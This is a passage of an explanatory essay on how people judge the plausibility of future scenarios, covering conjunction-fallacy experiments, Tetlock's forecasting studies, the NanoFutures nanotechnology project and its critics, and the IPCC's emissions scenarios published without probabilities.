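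Another of their experiments suggests that overlooked routes are not the whole explanation. In this one, each of 147 students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the higher figure to the second group, although every man in it also belongs to the first. The error rate fell to 31 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55, to 25 percent when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 percent with both changes. Scenario planners could easily make both changes to their own questions.

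### A story in five steps

Under the conjunction rule, two things together are never more probable than either one alone. The rule matters more as a story gets longer. The table uses invented numbers for a story in which hydrogen aircraft take over short flights in Europe.

| Step | Probability given the steps before it | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer flies a full-size hydrogen airliner | 0.7 | 0.70 |
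| Regulators approve it for passengers | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Large airports install hydrogen tanks | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| Airlines order it in large numbers | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| It carries most passengers on short European routes by 2045 | 0.7 | 0.17 |

Each of the five steps has a probability of 0.7, so the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. It fails about five times in six, even though each step is more likely than not. The failures are harder to picture because they come in five forms, none with a probability above 0.3. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan made of likely steps to succeed, even though it can fail in many unlikely ways.

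Critics of long stories can misuse this arithmetic. If regulatory approval made all the later steps nearly certain, the story's probability would be much higher than 0.17. That figure also covers only one route. If governments might order the aircraft when airlines would not, hydrogen is more likely to take over short flights than this story is to come true.

Readers may never do the multiplication, because they seem to judge a story one step at a time. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues analysed 23 cases in which people tried to make sense of complex situations. They describe people as building a chain of states and judging whether each transition is plausible. Someone who reads the hydrogen story this way accepts each of its five transitions and then the whole story. Readers of a long scenario such as *AI 2027*, which gives a date-by-date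 account of how AI might develop, must make many more of these judgements. Klein and colleagues studied people working out what was going on around them, so applying the model to stories about the future is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one.

People can find a longer story less surprising than one of its parts, which Shackle's rule for "and" forbids, so grading stories by surprise, as he proposed, does not solve the problem. Tversky and Kahneman observe that it is more surprising to hear that a tennis champion lost the first set than that she lost the first set but won the match. The second report includes the first but adds the win that people expected.

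### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

Consultants sell scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the technique on political experts, as he describes in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them imagine many ways in which Canada might break up, and many futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, who summarised the results for Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the whole set of outcomes added up to about 1 before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 1.58.

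An invented example shows how this can happen. An expert starts with a probability of 0.7 that Canada stays together and 0.3 that it breaks up. She then pictures three kinds of break-up in detail, giving 0.40 to Quebec leaving while the other provinces stay together, 0.28 to Quebec leaving and the others splitting, and 0.20 to a western province leaving first. None of these numbers looks absurd by itself, but they add up to 0.88 for break-up, and she still gives 0.7 to Canada staying together. If she priced betting tickets by these probabilities, she would pay £158 for a set certain to return £100.

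Tetlock calls experts who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs", and self-critical experts who draw on many ideas "foxes". Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the exercise inflated their estimates more, most of all when they specialised in the country concerned. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss odd possibilities. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect grew with the amount of detail and was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

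The effect shrank when Tetlock showed the experts that their numbers were inconsistent. Hedgehogs then tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative weights they had reached during the exercise. If the invented expert moved all the way to those weights, she would divide each of her estimates by their total, 1.58, leaving 0.56 for break-up and 0.44 for Canada staying together. Her probabilities would again add up to 1, but she would now think a break-up nearly twice as likely as she did at the start.

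Making probabilities consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Caplan reports that the exercises raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, though LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysts' estimates also depended on how finely the question divided up the outcomes, and a standard technique for comparing rival hypotheses did not make them more accurate. The researchers then made the estimates consistent with the rules of probability and averaged them across analysts, and the two steps together cut the average error by 61 percent.

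### What people go by when they judge plausibility

Connell and Keane (2006), in *A Model of Plausibility*, explain plausibility as fit with prior knowledge. Their program rates two-sentence scenarios from 0 to 10 by using a store of everyday facts to link the sentences, then scoring the link. In "The bottle fell off the shelf. The bottle smashed," the obvious link is that the fall caused the smash, since bottles are fragile and shelves are high. A scenario scores well when several separate facts support the link and the explanation is simple and involves little conjecture. It is plausible that a balloon lands on a pin and bursts, but less plausible that it melts, because the reader has to imagine a very hot pin. The program's scores closely matched people's ratings.

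None of these ingredients measures how often something happens. Adding a cause can make a story easier to explain while making it less probable. This would account for the result in Istanbul, where the invasion gave the superpowers a reason to break off relations. Details that explain nothing are less persuasive. In another version of the heart attack question, 58 percent of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29 percent.

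Connell and Keane used short descriptions of simple events, and most people have seen many things fall and break. Hardly anyone has watched a new technology transform an economy, so people's sense of what is plausible there may come from films or from what the last technology did. It is a much weaker guide to what is likely.

People also found imagined events more plausible the more the imagined world seemed to resemble the actual one. *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility* (De Brigard, Henne and Stanley, 2021) reports this finding from seven studies with 6,405 participants on counterfactuals, thoughts about how things could have gone differently. People who attended to the differences between the two worlds tended to find the events less plausible, and those who attended to the similarities found them more plausible.

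If the same holds for the future, a writer could make a scenario seem more plausible by opening with familiar details such as the school run and the morning train. Similarity to the present has some value as a guide, since most years closely resemble the year before. But over several decades, relying on it makes the futures that scenario planners most want people to consider seem less plausible.

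How plausible a story seems also depends on what the person judging it already knows. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. Experts were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way if they preferred settled explanations and were strongly committed to a theory that already explained what happened.

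Energy planners publish sets of pathways as plausible, but researchers have rarely asked how users judge that plausibility. Ricarda Schmidt-Scheele of the University of Stuttgart studied this in an article, *'Plausible' energy scenarios* (2020), and a book, *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020). The book draws on philosophy of science, psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tests its main hypotheses in an experiment. Schmidt-Scheele finds that users' assessments vary with the method behind the scenarios, so two teams could describe much the same energy system and get different assessments because one wrote a narrative and the other built a model.

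### Stories as a way to widen attention

Many scenario planners would say that experiments on probability don't address the purpose of scenarios, which is to help people notice futures they would otherwise ignore. People can learn from a story without believing it. Tversky and Kahneman partly agree, writing that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible, or set bounds on a probability. But they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

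Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, defend storytelling more broadly. They compare it to pencil and paper, a technology so common that people have stopped noticing it. In their view, a well-made story conveys knowledge that people feel before they can put it into words, and plausibility may matter more than probability in how people decide. Bayesians use probability to measure belief, whereas plausibility only proposes something to believe. One of their examples is Herodotus's account of how the Athenians consulted the oracle at Delphi when a Persian army invaded. The Athenians argued over whether the oracle's "wooden wall" meant a palisade or their ships, and decided on the ships. They won at sea without having estimated the odds. But historians have more reason to retell a decision like that one than the many that ended badly.

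Eidinow and Ramirez also describe how a story becomes plausible in conversation. A listener asks how it could really happen, the teller revises it until both are satisfied, and then they try it on someone else. Eidinow and Ramirez compare this to debugging software. The questions can remove mistakes. For example, an airport manager might notice that the hydrogen story leaves no room for the tanks. However, many repairs add a cause or an extra step, and each addition can only lower the probability of the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about a lawyer who fills in a guessed motive. The revised story may therefore be more coherent than the first draft but less likely to come true.

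People may also come to believe a vivid story a little just by taking it in. Tetlock only asked his experts to imagine ways Canada might break up, and their probability estimates rose. In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Peter Scoblic, who works on strategic foresight, warns that people may start to see evidence for a scenario everywhere, even while they tell themselves that it is not a prediction. He is just as wary of numbers, and asks whether a 72 percent probability means anything.

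Some scenario writers do want readers to believe their scenarios. Shell's planners wanted managers to expect an oil shortage. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* describes energy scenarios as tools for steering political, economic and academic efforts in a common direction, which they can do without being accurate as long as people find them credible. This purpose is almost the opposite of widening attention. The scenarios can also have large effects. Braunreiter (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, notes that they can guide investment and help companies justify or reject decisions.

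Tversky, Kahneman and Tetlock measured estimates, not whether an organisation noticed a danger sooner or prepared for it better, so their experiments cannot refute the claim that scenarios widen attention. A planner could accept all their results and still think it better to overestimate a neglected danger than to overlook it. Direct evidence that scenarios widen attention is modest, though. LeCompte reports that exercises about the past partly corrected experts' tendency to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. Derbyshire and colleagues report that, in a simulated exercise, their adapted method of scenario planning helped people to expect surprises.

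Overestimates distort an agency's priorities mainly when they affect some dangers more than others, and agencies write scenarios about only a few. A river flood and a cyberattack on hospitals might each have a probability of 0.1 and cause £100 million of damage. On expected cost, complete protection against either is worth up to £10 million. If the agency writes a scenario about the cyberattack alone, and its estimate of that probability rises by the same factor as the Canadian total, it will be willing to spend up to £15.8 million on the cyberattack but still only £10 million on the flood.

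A simple precaution is to record people's estimates before anyone reads the scenarios, then ask them to explain any change. People who have learned of a route they had overlooked can say what it is, while those who have only pictured the attack more vividly will probably find the change harder to explain.

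## The NanoFutures project and who certifies plausibility

The people in these experiments judged stories that nobody had checked beforehand. In NanoFutures, a project at Arizona State University, researchers described products that did not yet exist, asked scientists whether the products could work, and only then invited a wider public to debate them.

The project belonged to the university's Center for Nanotechnology in Society. Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and in the 2000s much of the talk was about products that nobody had made. A 2003 American law called for social scientists to work with nanotechnology researchers and influence the outcomes of the research, and the National Science Foundation funded the centre. Officials were also nervous about public opinion. According to Urueña, earlier trouble over genomics made American and European institutions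 keener on inclusive governance, and the scholar Arie Rip saw "nanophobia-phobia" in much of the discussion.

The researchers chose plausibility partly because they distrusted risk assessment. *Making Futures Public* (Rieder, 2013), which draws on interviews with them, describes plausibility as their counterproposal. "The risk paradigm is broken," one member of the centre told Rieder. The complaint was that risk assessors ask whether a technology is safe, but not who gains from it, who loses or whether anybody needs it. That is a good reason to assess more outcomes, but not to stop asking how likely they are. An assessor can try to estimate the chance that a medical sensor will widen the gap between rich and poor patients, as well as the chance that it will cause an infection.

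### Products without a society around them

The team wrote ten short descriptions of future products in the style of technical sales literature. It took the ideas from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction, kept to human identity, enhancement and biology, and aimed for a mix of near and distant products. Six of the descriptions appeared on the project's website.

| Scene | Product |
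|---|---|
| Engineered Tissues | A system that prints living tissue with blood vessels, for building new organs |
| Living with a Brain Chip | An implant that feeds information into the brain while the user rests |
| Automated Sewer Surveillance | Very fast DNA sequencing of waste water, to screen large populations |
| Disease Detector | A device that tracks a person's protein levels and finds illness before symptoms appear |
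| Barless Prison | An injected drug that limits prisoners' movement, activated by radio if they cross a boundary |
| Bionic Eyes | An implant that looks like a normal eye and adds magnification, infrared and night vision |

Selin, who worked on the project, calls these descriptions "scenes" to distinguish them from scenarios. A scenario usually has a beginning, a middle and an end and describes a world with politics and an economy, while a scene describes only the product. Selin calls the scenes naive, a deliberate choice that left readers free to raise their own concerns. She concedes that presenting the future as a set of products frames it in terms of markets and consumption, which may crowd out deeper questions about identity or religion.

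A scene contains fewer claims than a full scenario, so the conjunction rule lowers its probability less. But a brain chip requires advances in surgery, materials and the science of memory, which a brochure for the finished product can easily leave out.

### How scientists vetted the scenes

People tended to dismiss nanotechnology's future applications as impossible, which ended the discussion. The team wanted scientists to vet the scenes first so that nobody could reject them out of hand on technical grounds.

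Scientists were hard to recruit. Selin reports that the team first sent a mass mailing to scientists at the university with relevant expertise, and later delivered scenes by hand. The team then invited scientists to a focus group, which led to one session. It arranged the remaining sessions through personal contacts, and most of the scientists who came already knew the centre or had worked on science policy. A panel of sympathetic colleagues from one university is a narrow basis for certifying plausibility, and the same worry applies to the expert panels that governments convene to write scenarios for AI. This problem probably matters less for questions of physics than for questions about society, since a sympathetic engineer can still check the calculations.

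The invitation asked for "leaps in imagination", but also for any "glaring technical reasons" why a scene was invalid. In the session, scientists said whether the product was possible on current understanding, and whether the description was accurate and captured what was interesting about the technology. They also said whether there was a more elegant way to do the same thing and what would make the scene more plausible.

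The group then listed search terms for finding existing research on the product, such as "neuron chip". Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology searched 4,700 publications for these terms and reported the leading papers, authors, institutions and countries. Finally, the scientists drew up a roadmap by working backwards from the product to the research it would need. They listed the obstacles in order, with estimated dates for overcoming them.

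Selin calls the combination triangulation, which means using several imperfect checks together when nobody can validate a claim directly. The checks were not very independent, because the same scientists supplied the search terms and drew up the roadmap. Publications on neuron chips also show only that people are working on them, not that an implant will ever teach anyone a language overnight. In an earlier draft, Selin allowed that the vetting might seem scientifically deficient. It was surely better, though, than the more usual situation she compared it with, in which a single researcher makes an ungrounded prediction of what more funding in their own field would do for society.

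### What the vetting changed

Many of the sessions led only to small changes in wording or technology. A senior scientist and his laboratory approved the sewer scene at once: "Yes, that is exactly how it would work." The brain chip became a network of chips, because nobody knew in enough detail how the brain processes memory. This was a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. It made the scene easier to defend, since the new version seems to have relied less on any one theory of memory, whereas many revisions add to a story to make it more convincing.

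One scene that failed described an adjustable tattoo, made by injecting magnetic ink under the skin, which the wearer could rearrange into new designs with small electromagnets. An engineer used the equations for particles in magnetic fields of different strengths to explain why a magnet strong enough to move the particles would pull them towards itself and out of the tissue, when the design needed them to move sideways through the skin. He then worked hard on an alternative, in which someone injects the ink in a fixed design and later removes it all with a magnet. The project judged this removable tattoo plausible on the basis of known calculations.

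The tattoo is the best evidence that the vetting was a real test, because it shows that a scene could fail. It also counts against Selin's more general claim that people who deal in knowledge about the future lose the notions of evidence and proof, since the engineer had quite good evidence that the first tattoo would not work. But the removable tattoo is not among the six scenes on the website, and Selin does not say why the team dropped the other three of the original ten. The reasons would have helped to show how strict the vetting was.

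Some sessions were useful to the scientists too. Ira Bennett, who ran many of them, described one held at a laboratory meeting, where students competed to use their knowledge most creatively and the faculty reined in their less practical ideas. Members of the laboratory told him that the session had shown the students where their work might lead, beyond the daily tedium of experiments. Selin compares it to an oral exam. Students in an oral exam have reasons to agree with the professor, so this kind of session is a poor way to find out whether participants privately disagree.

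### What the scientists certified

Scientists often began by saying that nobody was doing the work a scene described. The facilitator then asked, "If one technical hurdle was surpassed, would this device work?" Through a series of such questions, the group worked out which hurdles remained and what research would be needed.

A "yes" to the facilitator's question does not show whether anyone will get past the hurdle, because a scientist could honestly say yes whether they put the chance at one in a hundred or nine in ten. The table lists the questions one might ask about the sewer scene and where the project addressed them.

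| Question | Where the project took it up |
|---|---|
| Would it work if sequencing were fast enough? | In the focus group |
| When might sequencing be fast enough? | In the roadmap, as an estimated date |
| Would cities pay for it, and would residents and courts accept it? | On the website, after the vetting |
| How likely are cities to do it by a given year? | Nowhere |

The scientists had certified that the products were technically possible, given certain advances, which is two rungs below plausible on Nordmann's ladder of standards. Selin acknowledges this, calling technical plausibility a first layer, secondary to the economic, social and political plausibility that the public phase would explore. But someone who hears that scientists found the barless prison plausible may well think they meant that prisons could be like this one day.

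The roadmaps' estimated dates for breakthroughs were forecasts. Selin's article does not give the dates, which would now be a useful record of how well the scientists judged their own fields. Asking the scientists for probabilities as well would have been a small step. Shell's exploration staff gave odds for finding oil, and a biologist who expects fast sequencing by about 2015 can probably say how surprised she would be if it took until 2030.

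One of the centre's researchers gave Rieder a better argument for leaving likelihoods out. People lift weights at the gym to prepare for whatever strains they will face, he said, not because they expect a beam to fall on their chest. Thinking through imagined technologies could likewise build a general capacity, and would be worthwhile even if none of the products ever arrived. This seems right, but time at the gym is limited, and people train differently depending on the strains they expect. A society that can rehearse for only six technologies out of hundreds also has to choose which six, and likelihood is one obvious consideration.

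Sewer surveillance, one of the project's six scenes, has more or less arrived. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies in many countries tested waste water for the virus's genetic material to follow its spread through whole cities. The people who chose the scene deserve some credit, but the project gave no odds for any of the six, so nobody can say whether one success in six is better or worse than they expected.

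### The public phase

The website opened in May 2008. Users could criticise the scenes in a discussion forum, write their own, or rewrite existing ones on a wiki, adding the social detail that would turn a scene into a scenario. The site stated that the scenes were fictional and not predictions.

The team invited several groups:

- social scientists who study science and technology
- scientists and engineers with grants from the national nanotechnology programme
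- campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations
- people who work on public policy
- members of organisations with an interest in nanotechnology, such as the Foresight Institute, a think tank that promotes its benefits
- alumni of the university, and citizens who had taken part in an earlier public forum on nanotechnology

Selin acknowledges that the alumni and the citizens from the earlier forum did not represent the general public, and that the website excluded people without internet access. Most of the other groups already had a professional or personal interest in nanotechnology. The forum's citizens had also received detailed background information and met experts, so they knew far more about the subject than most people.

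One purpose of the forum was to find out whether these communities judged plausibility differently. Selin thought they probably would, but her article does not test this and refers readers to an analysis of the entries in *Envisioning nanotechnology*. There, Selin and Hudson ask how far the exercise led to genuine dialogue and discuss the risks and benefits of using multimedia tools in social research. As a sign of success, Selin reports that science teachers, an environmental group, defence analysts and museum professionals soon asked about using the site and the scenes in their own work. This suggests that the scenes made good teaching material, but it is not evidence that anyone's idea of what was plausible had changed.

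The website has since gone offline, but a web archive has copies. Projects like this one often reach fewer people than their organisers hope. Rieder also studied TECHNOLIFE, a European project that used short films to start online debates. More than 200 people registered for its forums, but one of its researchers admitted to having naively hoped to reach many more.

The scenes had to be plausible, but Bennett also wanted them to be provocative enough to get a response. On the website, the barless prison's drug had effects that ranged from mild nausea to death. Provocation is a reasonable way to start a discussion, but it makes it harder to find out what people think is plausible, because vivid stories tend to seem more likely than they are. Selin was aware that the project could influence the people it studied. She writes that choosing one scene over another already directs the conversation,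 and that a set of scenes that were all good or all bad would be propaganda. The team tried to balance the set, which meant relying partly on its own view of which products were good.

The order of the two phases also mattered, because scientists saw the scenes first and could remove them, so the public started from a list that specialists had approved. DEEPEN, another European project in Rieder's study, gave six groups of lay people a set of posters that mixed images, quotations and newspaper cuttings, and let them choose what to discuss. One was a church group, and another was made up of women who used organic products and alternative therapies. This approach is more likely to reveal what worries people, but participants may spend their time discussing something physically impossible. NanoFutures partly made up for its narrower start by letting users write new scenes.

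### Von Schomberg on the problem behind the product

The journal that published Selin's article also published a commentary by René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission. In *On Identifying Plausibility and Deliberative Public Policy*, von Schomberg (2011) calls the project a considerable step forward and ends by asking for a couple more like it. His main criticism is that a product scene contains an unstated view of what the problem is. The disease detector, for instance, is probably based on the assumption that doctors must identify every disease, even if they can't treat it or the person doesn't feel ill. People who start from the detector may never discuss how changes in the way people live could prevent the disease.

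He makes the same point about food. He thinks world hunger is mainly a problem of politics and distribution, and that it is irresponsible to direct the public's hopes and fears primarily towards faster technical innovation. He would analyse the problems and the technologies that might affect them before writing any scenes.

Selin would presumably reply that she left out the social context so that participants could supply it, and forum users were free to say that the detector addressed the wrong problem. But people who have just read about a clever device are more likely to talk about the device than about exercise and diet. A simple remedy would be to print a non-technical solution to the same problem beside each scene.

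Von Schomberg raises a second difficulty in deciding who should certify plausibility, which is that experts sometimes disagree about the foundations of a subject. His examples include the dispute between K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who believed that machines could build objects molecule by molecule, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who did not. If the team had recruited its focus group from Drexler's supporters, the group would have passed scenes that Smalley's supporters would have rejected. Von Schomberg says that such disputes reach the public long before scientists settle them, and that governments that overlook them take sides too early. He wants officials to identify them first. In these cases, reporting that half the specialists think a device is impossible, or giving each specialist's probability estimate, would be more useful than calling the device "plausible".

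He also doubts that public debate is enough. Participants may not represent the interests of people who are absent, and public disagreement often just repeats the disagreement among scientists. He would have officials apply agreed filters to the results, such as the precautionary principle and cost-benefit analysis. Cost-benefit analysis of an uncertain technology normally requires probabilities, so his proposal would require someone to supply them before a decision.

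### Nordmann's objection to future worlds

More fundamentally, Nordmann doubts that foresight methods can settle questions of "plausibility squared", which concern events in a world that is itself only plausible.

The vetting mostly avoided this problem. The engineer's equations for magnetic particles will be as good in 2050 as they were in 2008, so he could reject the tattoo without imagining a future society. In the public phase, however, a user who wanted to say whether voters would accept the barless prison had to imagine a country that already had radio-controlled drugs and guess what its voters would be like. The scientists' verdicts were therefore better supported than any the public could give, although Selin regarded the public's part as the main purpose of the project.

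Nordmann argues that anyone who assesses a technology has already claimed that it is plausible, and should bear the burden of proof. For example, someone who studies the risks of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth implies that somebody might do it. NanoFutures at least accepted this burden by asking scientists to look for reasons why each scene would fail. But Nordmann also warns that experts who supply the futures their clients ask for lend "quasi-scientific authority to popular images of the future". NanoFutures is fairly open to that criticism, because it took some of its ideas from science fiction and had scientists approve them.

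In earlier work that Urueña summarises, Nordmann called a related habit the "if and then" syndrome. People grant an uncertain "if" for the sake of argument and soon discuss its consequences as though they were on their way. He thought this could make one future look inevitable, distract from more pressing present issues, and create an illusion of control. The facilitator's question in the vetting sessions had exactly this form, but it did little harm because the scientists went on to list the hurdles. The habit is more of a problem in the scenes themselves, which are written like sales literature and leave out the "if".

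Nordmann's alternative is to do without claims about the future. People can identify what is wrong with the present world, compare schemes for a better one, and pick the best as a blueprint. This would suit some decisions well. A city that wants less disease can compare clinics, clean water and sensors without describing life in 2050. But it still needs some idea of what each would achieve, and for a sensor nobody has built, that idea is a belief about the future, though a more modest one.

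### Boenink and Urueña in defence of scenarios

According to Urueña, the philosopher Marianne Boenink replies that such scenarios do not aim to predict, and that careful ones show that technology and morality could develop in several ways. Boenink has worked on scenarios in which moral views change along with the technology, and Nordmann cites a study she wrote with two colleagues when he argues that people's values will have changed. Such scenarios partly address his worry because they make the change in values explicit, so readers can dispute it.

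Boenink accepts that some techniques are more likely than others to make a single future look fixed. Her defence works best when readers see several different outcomes, but NanoFutures gave them one version of each product and relied on users to write the others. Even a varied set of scenarios has a weakness, because every scenario about the brain chip includes the chip. Tetlock's experts thought a break-up of Canada was more likely after they had imagined several versions of it. Readers of varied stories about a technology may likewise become more confident that it is coming, even as they become less sure of its effects.

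Selin also responded to Nordmann. According to Urueña, she regretted that he had no background in futures studies, where scholars systematically compare different uses of the future. Her criticism may be fair, but it does not address his argument about future worlds.

Urueña offers a fuller defence. He separates four ways of using accounts of the future: to predict, to plan towards a goal, to explore alternatives, and to examine the assumptions behind the accounts themselves. He thinks Nordmann's criticisms apply to some of these uses but hardly at all to the last, which Nordmann himself favours. On this view, a scene about bionic eyes records what people now believe about bodies, medicine and progress. Arguing about whether the scene is plausible and desirable is useful mainly because it brings out those beliefs. He adds that treating a future as real is not always a mistake. With climate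 change, for example, people may do more harm by treating the consequences as an abstraction.

Urueña's *Understanding "plausibility"* distinguishes two roles for the concept. It can limit the set of futures by serving as a criterion each must meet, and it can enable people to think about the future in the first place. NanoFutures used it in both ways. The vetting limited the set of scenes, and the forum was supposed to open up discussion of those that remained.

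Only the first role produces anything like a certificate. If the argument is what matters, most of the benefit goes to the people who took part in it, such as the engineer who worked on the tattoo and the students at the laboratory meeting. A minister who later reads that a scene is "plausible" benefits little, and would learn much more from the roadmap. She cannot tell from the word which hurdles remain, or whether the scientists spent ten minutes or a month on the scene.

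Urueña concludes that researchers cannot judge the value of such exercises by theory alone and have to look at how each one worked in practice. This is reasonable, but it means his defence needs evidence of what participants learned. The obvious test is to record participants' assumptions before and after a debate and see whether they can state them more clearly or have changed any.

### Does plausibility only restate the present?

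Fischer and Dannenberg would give a different answer about who certifies plausibility. They argue that plausibility rests on dominant ideas about the present. If so, a panel of experts mostly passes on what its culture already takes for granted. Futures Garden's *How Plausibility Shapes the Futures We Can Imagine*, a summary of their framework, describes a feedback loop. People act on the futures they find plausible, their actions shape the present, and the new present makes the same futures seem plausible again. For example, a city council that cannot imagine its centre without cars will build more car parks, which make a car-free centre even harder to imagine.

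Selin's description of the vetting fits this account fairly well. The scientists had no proof that a product would work, so they looked for arguments that conformed to current technical knowledge. This was the right approach for the tattoo. The equations for magnetic particles are also part of what people currently believe, but they have held up in many experiments, and a future that contradicts them should fail the vetting. Beliefs about what voters will tolerate or what families will look like have much less evidence behind them, so Fischer and Dannenberg's warning matters more for those beliefs.

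Their account does not help anyone distinguish a future that seems implausible because it is unfamiliar from one that seems implausible because it is very unlikely. Both feel the same to the person judging. Forecasters who give probabilities also rely on their existing beliefs and may be just as biased towards the familiar. But if they regularly give low probabilities to unfamiliar events that then happen, their record will eventually show the bias. The record of a panel that only sorts futures into plausible and implausible gives much less evidence of bias, because the events it called plausible did not have to happen.

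### Grading by evidence in Phoenix

Wiek and colleagues, whose scenarios for Phoenix came from the same circle of researchers in Arizona, tried to make the judgement depend less on a panel by requiring evidence that a scenario is "occurrable". This lets a reader who was not on the panel look at a precedent cited as evidence and decide whether it is a good one.

Suppose a scenario says that by 2050 Phoenix residents drink recycled waste water, most households have given up their lawns, and the population has doubled. Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, has turned waste water into drinking water since 1968, which is strong evidence that a dry city can do it. Some desert cities have paid residents to remove grass, and many cities have doubled in size. There is therefore good evidence that each part is "occurrable". The evidence for the whole scenario is weaker, because a city that does one of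 these things need not do the others. A grader who checks each part separately could easily miss this.

Experts still judge matters such as whether Windhoek is similar enough to Phoenix, but they have to point to something that other people can inspect. Grading also allows finer distinctions than a pass-or-fail decision. The NanoFutures website presented both the sewer scene and the brain chip as plausible, but grading by precedent would have ranked the sewer scene well above the brain chip. In 2008, health agencies were already testing sewage for poliovirus, while nobody had come close to an implant that feeds knowledge into a resting brain.

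## Climate emissions scenarios published without likelihoods

Any projection of global warming depends on an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Modelling groups around the world use the same few emissions scenarios so that they can compare results. For most of the past quarter-century, scenario developers called these scenarios plausible or valid and declined to say how likely they were. Climate research is probably the largest test of publishing scenarios without likelihoods, because thousands of researchers, engineers and officials have had to decide what to do with them.

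The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a special report on emissions scenarios in 2000. Six modelling teams produced 40 scenarios and sorted them into four families. A1 described a world with fast economic growth and new technology, A2 a divided world with a growing population, B1 a world with global cooperation and a cleaner economy, and B2 a world with local solutions. The teams split A1 into three groups by energy source. A1FI relied heavily on fossil fuels, A1T mostly avoided them, and A1B mixed the two. None of the scenarios included new climate policies. The IPCC called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

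The IPCC published its scenarios without likelihoods partly because of a version of the complete-list argument that Shell's planners used. It held that nobody can quantify the uncertainty that comes from what modellers have left out. It also pointed to the wide range of emissions in the existing literature, and to further uncertainty in going from emissions to climate and from climate to impacts.

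"Equally valid" is an unfortunate phrase because readers can easily take it to mean "equally likely", and even that reading doesn't determine the probabilities. If a reader weights the four families equally and then divides A1's share equally among its three groups, A1FI, the most fossil-intensive future, has a probability of 1/12. If the reader instead weights all six groups equally (three in A1 and one in each other family), its probability is 1/6, twice as high because of how the modellers grouped the scenarios.

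### Schneider's calculation

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that if the experts who wrote the scenarios would not estimate their likelihood, users would make worse estimates themselves.

To show how much this could matter, he combined emissions scenarios with estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He then counted how many combinations led to more than 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, his chosen threshold for dangerous climate change. The share was 23 percent with one selection of inputs and 39 percent with another. Nobody had judged how likely the inputs were, so neither figure was a considered estimate of the risk, but a minister could easily have mistaken either for one.

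A later calculation on Stephen Schneider's website compares the A1FI and A1T scenarios using the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates of climate sensitivity. Warming passes 3.5 °C before 2100 with the 50th and 90th percentile estimates in A1FI, but only with the 90th in A1T. The chance of passing that threshold is therefore at least 50 percent in A1FI and between 10 and 50 percent in A1T.

If the two chances are 0.6 and 0.2 and there are only two possible futures, the overall chance depends on the weight a reader gives to A1FI.

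| Probability of A1FI | Probability of A1T | Chance of more than 3.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Climate science can estimate how likely an outcome is under each emissions scenario, for example 0.6 under one and 0.2 under another. But without probabilities for the scenarios themselves, a government cannot tell whether the overall chance of that outcome is 0.3 or 0.5.

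Users soon supplied their own odds. By July 2001, climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming had assumed that 35 of the IPCC's scenarios were equally likely, and said they did so because the IPCC had not assigned likelihoods. This assumption gave more weight to the types of future that the IPCC's teams had happened to write more scenarios about.

### Do choices have probabilities?

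Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the leading figures behind the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider that July. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements. Emissions depend on what people choose to do, and nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count how often each outcome occurs. Unlike the weather, people also respond to forecasts.

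Some human choices do have frequencies that can be used to estimate probabilities. Demographers estimate birth rates from long records, and the United Nations has published probabilistic population projections since 2014. Population is one of the main inputs to an emissions scenario. Other inputs have much thinner records because the world has never deliberately tried to replace its whole energy system, so their probabilities would have to be subjective. Grübler and Nakicenovic could object that such a probability is just an opinion, but the judgement that a scenario belongs in the set is also an opinion.

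Their point that publishing a forecast can make it wrong is harder to answer. Suppose experts correctly estimate the probability of very high emissions at 0.4, but publishing the estimate alarms governments so much that they pass new laws, which reduce the probability to 0.2.

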